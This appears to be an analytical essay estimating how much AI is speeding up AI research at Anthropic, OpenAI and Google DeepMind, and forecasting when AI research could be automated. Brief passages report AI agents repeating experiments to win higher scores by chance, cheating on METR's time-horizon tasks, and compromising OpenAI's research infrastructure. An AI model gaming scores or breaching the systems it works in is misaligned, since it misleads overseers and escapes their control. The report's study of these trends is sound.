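Here *U* is the gain in a researcher's output, *g* is how many times faster coding goes per hour, and *M* is the increase in code, which is 8. The number *σ* measures how easily code replaces other work, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the same kind of measure for labour and compute.

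| *σ* | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (code hardly replaces other work) | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |
| 3 (code easily replaces other work) | 4.2× | 95% | 3.1× |

The gain barely changes because researchers rearrange their time. If code can't replace thinking, they spend less time coding and more time thinking once coding gets faster, so eight times as much code means that coding speed rose by far more than eight times. If code can replace thinking well, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code.

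This stability is partly a coincidence, because *σ* has little effect when *M* is close to *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If Anthropic's engineers merged fifty times as much code, the same formulas would give a gain of 3.7 with *σ* at 0.5 and 13.5 with *σ* at 2. Outsiders will therefore learn less about research from code counts as those counts grow.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Kwa gets a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a 2025 METR trial, developers produced roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for that lowers the gain to about 2. People also build things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and some write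 more code because it has become fun. Kwa still puts the gain per researcher at around 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree.

The gain for a whole laboratory is smaller still, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done with the same compute, the laboratory speeds up by 2.83<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.77 times. To double the laboratory's pace, AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive.

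### Asking the people who use it

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic relied on such a survey when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests, so the main evidence was the opinion of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence could not support the conclusion.

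The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Employees also read in the survey's introduction that the company would use the results to rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see".

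Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic wrote only to those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR pointed out in the original version of the review that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had brought no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field.

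People can even be wrong about whether AI helps. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which is no longer much of a factor at Anthropic.

Self-reported gains have since grown much larger. The median Anthropic employee in a March 2026 survey reported four times their usual output. By October, users of the best internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

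The meaning of "four times as productive" is unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a strict reading in which AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely. By Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold gain would make the laboratory 3.9 times as fast, and no measurement of actual progress shows a speedup close to that.

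OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or, as a separate choice, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). This is a better question than how many times faster people feel, and it produces a far smaller number. But it is still hypothetical, and people may dislike giving up colleagues for reasons other than output.

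### Counting tokens and experiments

Spending on agents is growing faster than anything else the companies report. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of tokens a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 a day in October. For each researcher, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, up from half a workday in May.

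These figures measure how much work the agents attempt. An agent uses tokens when it solves a problem, but also when it gets stuck or repeats an experiment to get a higher score by chance. In its shadow evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget without contributing anything new.

Counts of experiments measure research a little more directly, but they have similar faults. OpenAI reported that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But their compute had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also gives experiments that test safety and security changes the same weight as ones that improve a model. Such tests used most of the compute for reinforcement-learning experiments on OpenAI's largest models from July 20 to August 6, after agents had compromised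 the company's research infrastructure.

Smaller signs are sometimes more convincing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents had evidently taken over this troubleshooting, which had been slowing researchers down, but nobody knows how much faster the models improved as a result.

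### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from measuring the models themselves. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether its models were improving faster and whether AI was the cause. They published their findings on November 5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), by thezvi, says that METR could see test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staff numbers. METR also conducted about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up.

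METR's central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

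Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. With released models alone, a sceptic could argue that there was one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no change in the trend. Documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. We can use the formula from Ho and colleagues to estimate how much algorithms and data contributed instead. For leading models in general, more compute had been adding about 0.27 units of capability a year, and better algorithms and data about 0.30. If Anthropic had the same mix, and compute still adds 0.27, then algorithms and data must now add about 0.81, or 2.7 times as much as before, for the total to grow 1.9 times as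 fast. Measured by the reduction in compute needed to reach the same capability, the yearly gain from algorithms and data would rise from 6-fold to more than 100-fold.

A 100-fold gain in general training efficiency is hard to believe. The result may be partly due to the uncertain estimate of how much compute adds, but it also makes sense if Anthropic has become much better at training models on the kind of task in its index.

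### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR stresses how uncertain this is. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate. AI therefore makes its current pace about 1.6 times what it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). By Greenblatt's rule, that speedup requires researchers to be about 2.4 times as productive. This is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which was based on the code figures and used none of the same data. The two estimates cover different months and depend on rough assumptions, so their agreement may be luck. Both imply that the self-reported gain of 12 is far too high, at least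 as a measure of overall research output.

People still lead the research at Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but researchers at the company described early signs that this might change soon.

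METR also looked for the kind of limit that sceptics expect, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence against an early stall that any outside group has published. But METR says it is not confident in its current view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed the supporting analysis from the public version of the assessment, which weakens the evidence further.

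### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central claims. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say how large the speed-up is.

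Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it stood to benefit from looking fast. It was also calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence of fast progress strengthens that case. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access and free use of their models. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but bias would be easier to rule out if others could repeat the analysis.

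The measurement covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on messier work may have sped up less, so the figure is weak evidence about research judgement.

Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until 2025, so the comparison may mix the effect of AI assistance with the delayed benefit of a method that people had invented.

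METR's figure could instead be too low if AI has begun to take over more research tasks and the acceleration is still increasing. Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In April it said that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace. In August it still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in a separate document published on November 5, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. These estimates don't all measure the same quantity, so they can't be combined into a single trend, but none of them suggests a slowdown.

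### OpenAI's agents and who had the ideas

OpenAI published its own figures in November. Its researchers' agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The average conceals large differences between kinds of work, which OpenAI and press reports on its figures break down as follows:

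| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The rows overlap because some are single tasks and others are broad categories, but they still show that "coding" is too broad a label for what agents do well. Monitoring a training run is repetitive and the agent can quickly detect when something breaks, while code that serves a model to millions of people has to fit a large existing system and the hardware it runs on.

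An agent with a 46% success rate can save much less than 46% of a researcher's time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The expected time is 1 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.6 hours, which saves only 13%. At a 79% success rate the expected time is about 1.6 hours, and at 25% it is longer than doing the task by hand. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that checking takes real time because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of correction.

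OpenAI acknowledges that the doubling since March may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks went from 19% of the total to 51%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating harder and longer tasks over time. If that continued, the agents improved more than the success rate suggests.

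The November report also covers who had the main ideas behind two recent models, which bears more directly on research judgement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes the answers. Pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another, who had the main idea, said it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

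Staff also thought they were still better than the agents at choosing which ideas to test. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that this advantage would last. These accounts are recollections about two models, and it is often hard to say who had an idea in a long conversation. But asking who had each central idea measures research judgement more closely than any count of code or tokens.

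OpenAI's figures show nothing close to a doubling of overall progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI itself estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, and the periods overlap.

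### A steady line at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

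A few weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The company had released more models in the meantime, so the situation may have changed. Or the two accounts may describe the same situation, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making the models arrive or improve any faster.

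AI could be speeding up research even when the index rises steadily, if improvements are getting harder to find. Suppose matching last year's progress takes 1.5 times as much research, and AI makes the same researchers 1.5 times as productive. The index would rise by the same amount as last year, and the company would correctly report no acceleration, even though progress would have slowed without AI. A steady index is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping. Acceleration wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause, either.

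| Laboratory | Who measured | Pace on a capability index | Who leads the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, using company data | 1.9 times the earlier rate | People, with AI mainly as an assistant |
| OpenAI | The company | 16.4 points a year, close to Epoch AI's 14 for the field | People, with some pretraining ideas developed together with Codex |
| Google DeepMind | The company | Steady | People, who steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes |

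The laboratories may really differ in how well they use AI. But Anthropic's slow start, which worried METR, could also explain much of the contrast, since a company that doubles a low rate may only be catching up with its rivals. To find out, an outside group would have to apply the same index and the same earlier period to all three companies, including their unreleased models.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

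The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. A simple model shows what this would mean. Suppose every unit of progress that people and new chips bring about lets AI contribute a further *g* units. Those lead to *g*<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. The total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

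The process can sustain itself only if *g* reaches 1, because each contribution from AI then leads to another at least as large. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak for that, *g* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.25.

METR's figures came out two months later. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range, they imply the following:

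| Anthropic's pace compared with its old rate | Pace without AI | *g* | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Only the lowest of these three figures fits Naam's estimate. Even at the highest, the feedback could not yet keep research accelerating by itself. This conversion is rough because the strength of the feedback depends on how it is defined. It also uses progress on checkable tasks, so Naam could still be right about research as a whole.

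The model's main weakness is that it treats *g* as fixed, when *g* should rise as AI takes over more of the work. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Code is a poor measure of research, but output that more than triples in half a year makes any fixed estimate of *g* doubtful. The better test of Naam's claim is whether the pace of progress keeps increasing. If it doubled once and then held steady, the feedback would be helping but not compounding.

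Naam's claim is in any case an argument against runaway progress. Feedback too weak to sustain itself still adds to the gains from people and chips, so progress would continue as long as they kept contributing.

### Faster progress while people choose the ideas

METR had already criticised Anthropic's February report for treating full automation as the only danger sign. Progress could still speed up enormously if people set the direction while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. The November figures suggest a mild version of this has begun, at least at Anthropic and on tasks whose results can be checked.

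If the limit L is research judgement, the stall argument also has to assume that capability growth depends on removing L. The past year is a problem for this assumption, because capability has grown as fast as before or faster at all three laboratories while AI's research judgement has remained worse than people's.

Laboratories also seem to have room to speed up further before people's judgement becomes the main constraint. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.6 means that AI has taken over at least 38% of people's work (1 − 1/1.6), even if it does that part instantly. If people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and this makes up 20% of the work, as in the earlier example, the speed-up can't exceed 5. A laboratory at 1.6 could therefore go a good deal faster by automating more of the execution, provided it has enough chips for the experiments.

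But a speed-up in execution could hide a shortage of ideas for a while. Suppose a laboratory has a backlog of promising ideas that would have taken two years to test at its old pace. People still come up with new ideas as fast as the laboratory used to test them, but agents now help it test ideas 1.6 times as fast. The backlog shrinks by 0.6 years' worth of ideas every year, so it lasts about 3.3 years. After that, the laboratory can test ideas only as fast as people have them, and its progress falls back to the old rate. METR's search for bottlenecks covered the next 12 months, so it could easily miss such a limit.

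Falling back to the old rate would not be a stall unless good ideas were also becoming rarer, but it would be the slowdown that sceptics about research judgement should expect. Two kinds of internal data would give early warning of it: the number of promising ideas waiting to be tested, and OpenAI's record of who had the central ideas behind each model. If agents' success rates kept climbing over the next several models while people still had nearly all the central ideas, research judgement would look like a separate ability that doesn't improve just because execution does.

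## Estimating how far off automated AI research is

People estimate when an automated AI researcher will arrive by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, counting the research tasks it has taken over, or relying on forecasters, because none of the laboratories' figures gives a date. Their estimates range from early 2027 to about 2040. Much of this range exists because people define automation differently and disagree about how far to trust tests with checkable answers.

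### How METR measures the time horizon

To measure the time horizon, or the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also hires experienced people to do most of the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours. Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

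$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *β* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent works. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

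The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released since 2024.

### From hours to a month of work

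Suppose the best model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, which was about the most that METR's tasks could then measure. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4$$

If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it will reach a month in March 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that will take about two years. The starting horizon is also uncertain, and could have been anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the faster trend, starting at 55 hours gives a date at the end of August 2026, while starting at 8.5 hours gives June 2027.

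*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on November 20, provides a newer starting point, based on a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the example, which started from 16 hours in March, the faster trend predicts 54 hours by September and the slower one 29. A 40-hour working week falls between them, although the two measurements use different tasks.

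The horizon is much shorter at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, *β* in the formula is 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would then have a 10-minute horizon at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

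### What changes on messy tasks

METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Transformer points out that METR's original tasks involve no other agents and that few require careful use of a scarce resource. AI researchers, however, have to coordinate with colleagues and share a limited supply of chips.

The new suite includes some work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

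Horizons on real research tasks are shorter still. OpenAI gives its agents' success rates for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, in both March and October. Fitting METR's curve through each month's two points gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

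Extending the first row to a month of work gives May 2029, and extending the second gives 2041. Two points a month can't support much precision, but Naam also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

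The slow growth at 80% may be due as much to the tasks as to the agents. If 15% of tasks are impossible as researchers word them, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). OpenAI's researchers have also been delegating harder work over time. But these explanations can't account for the whole gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on researchers' actual work, and automating AI research requires success at the actual work.

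| Starting point | Doublings to a month | If each takes 105 days | If each takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80%, March 2026 | 5.4 | October 2027 | May 2029 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 2.2 hours at 50% on OpenAI's own tasks, October 2026 | 6.2 | August 2028 | June 2030 |

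### How wrong an extrapolated horizon can be

Measurements of the longest horizons are very noisy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite took people 16 hours or more. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 when it excluded them, and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 16 months of progress on the faster trend.

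Forecasts of the horizon have tended to be too low. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours with more than three months of the year left.

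Nobody knows what horizon would be enough, either. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, long based its forecasts on METR's measurements. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), it calls this uncertainty a huge weakness of the method and doubts whether any finite horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. Requiring a horizon of a working year instead of a working month adds 3.6 doublings, which would take about one year on the faster trend and two on the slower.

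The horizon's most serious problem for judging whether progress will stall is that it gives little warning of a plateau. A curve that will later level off looks exponential at first. METR notes that if you fit such a curve to its early part, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. The November measurements don't show that slowdown yet.

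### Counting the tasks that remain

A count of tasks comes closer to what we want to know, because it covers parts of research that METR's software tasks leave out. Epoch AI used this scale to rate the more than sixty tasks on its list:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
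| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI's ratings from June 2026 are a subjective first attempt, so they don't yet form a trend. If people repeated the ratings every few months, they could extrapolate the share of tasks rated 4 or 5.

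Anthropic has a similar measure. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. Inc. Russia (2026) reports these figures from a letter the UK's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister. Doing most of the work under supervision is roughly a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The company had recorded no fully autonomous development of new models, which would need a 5.

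A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in February 2028. But new methods usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. An S-curve through the same points reaches 90% at the end of January 2027, 99% around the start of June and 99.9% in late September. Going from 90% to 99.9% takes eight months, slightly longer than going from 10% to 90%.

Even this is optimistic about the last few tasks, because it assumes they resemble the ones AI has already taken over. The tasks left at the end will probably be those with slow feedback, few recorded examples and no automatic score, such as deciding whether to try a new training recipe at full scale.

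Full automation will also take longer because every task has to be automated. Suppose there are sixty tasks, and each has a 90% chance of being automated by some date. If the chances were independent, the probability that all sixty would be done is 0.9<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.2%. For a 50% chance of automating them all, each task would need a chance of about 98.9%. The chances aren't independent, since one better model can improve many tasks at once, and AI might do without some tasks altogether. But even if the average rating is high, the last task could still take a long time to automate.

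Counting automated tasks also gives writing a summary memo the same weight as choosing a research direction. The share of tasks automated is therefore a poor guide to how much automation speeds up research, though it better indicates when research could continue without people.

### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasters can combine all this evidence, but they often predict different events. On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Jack Clark of Anthropic published an estimate in May, in *Automating AI Research*, and Ege Erdil gave his in the debate Patel published on November 27. OpenAI has set targets, which are not quite forecasts, since a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or impress investors.

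| Who | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team with no AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
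| OpenAI | An automated "research intern" | Target of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's first milestone compares two teams, so AI could pass it while people still added something useful. Clark's event rules that out, but requires only that AI could plausibly do the work. If Erdil's "full automation" means the whole economy, his date for AI research alone would be earlier than 2040.

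What surprised the AI Futures Project most was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a chance below 4% to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of extrapolating from the new figure:

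| Method | When AI could replace the human researchers |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| A straight line through recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's share of tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates rely on Anthropic's figures from the same few months, so they are not independent of one another. METR's own account, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The model is also sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. When the group assumed that AI had already sped up progress 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the speed-up would then be growing more slowly.

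The blogger thezvi puts the chance of reaching the first milestone in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and, barring a deliberate slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Patel, formerly a sceptic, now expects AI to match the best researchers within a couple of years. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasters had worked independently, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed of them belong to a small circle whose premises are still hotly contested.

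Clark's reasons depend less on one report. Anthropic tests its models by having them make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, small open models fine-tuned by AI agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human teams. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much or all of AI engineering, and that most progress in the field comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. He doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he doubts that it needs to. That is an argument against premise 2 of the stall argument, and most of the evidence for it comes from tasks that a program can score.

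It is hard to say whether OpenAI met its September target, because "intern" doesn't specify a success rate. In October its agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, which would be a poor record for a human intern. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the 2028 target, according to the Indian Express.

Erdil's two estimates are more consistent than they may seem. If AI research isn't automated during the current rapid growth in compute, automating it may take much longer, because companies can't sustain that growth. *METR Time Horizons* similarly argues that continued scaling would cost trillions of dollars after 2030, and that progress would then depend on years of smaller gains in efficiency.

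### How good the forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

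The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April.

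But most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The scenario in *AI 2027* was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that benchmark scores will rise slowly, but a weaker reason to expect automated research early. A forecaster can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still overestimate how much of that progress carries over to research judgement. Nobody can score forecasts of automated research until it happens or the predicted dates pass.

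Forecasters' revisions also give an idea of how far off their dates may be. Eli Lifland's median date for AI that could replace human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). When forecasts move by a year or more between updates, a one-year margin around the latest date is too narrow.

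### Adding a stall to an estimate

None of the extrapolations includes a stall, but anyone can add one by choosing a probability and a length. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that an automated AI researcher exists by the end of year *t* if there is no stall. These values are illustrative:

| End of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | 20% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 91% |

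The median is in spring 2029. Now suppose that, with probability *p*, progress stalls at the end of 2027 and resumes *L* years later where it left off. The chance of automation by the end of year *t* becomes

$$(1-p)\,F(t) + p\,S(t)$$

where *S*(*t*) stays at 20% during the stall and equals *F*(*t* − *L*) afterwards. With a 30% chance of a four-year stall, for instance, the figure for the end of 2029 is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

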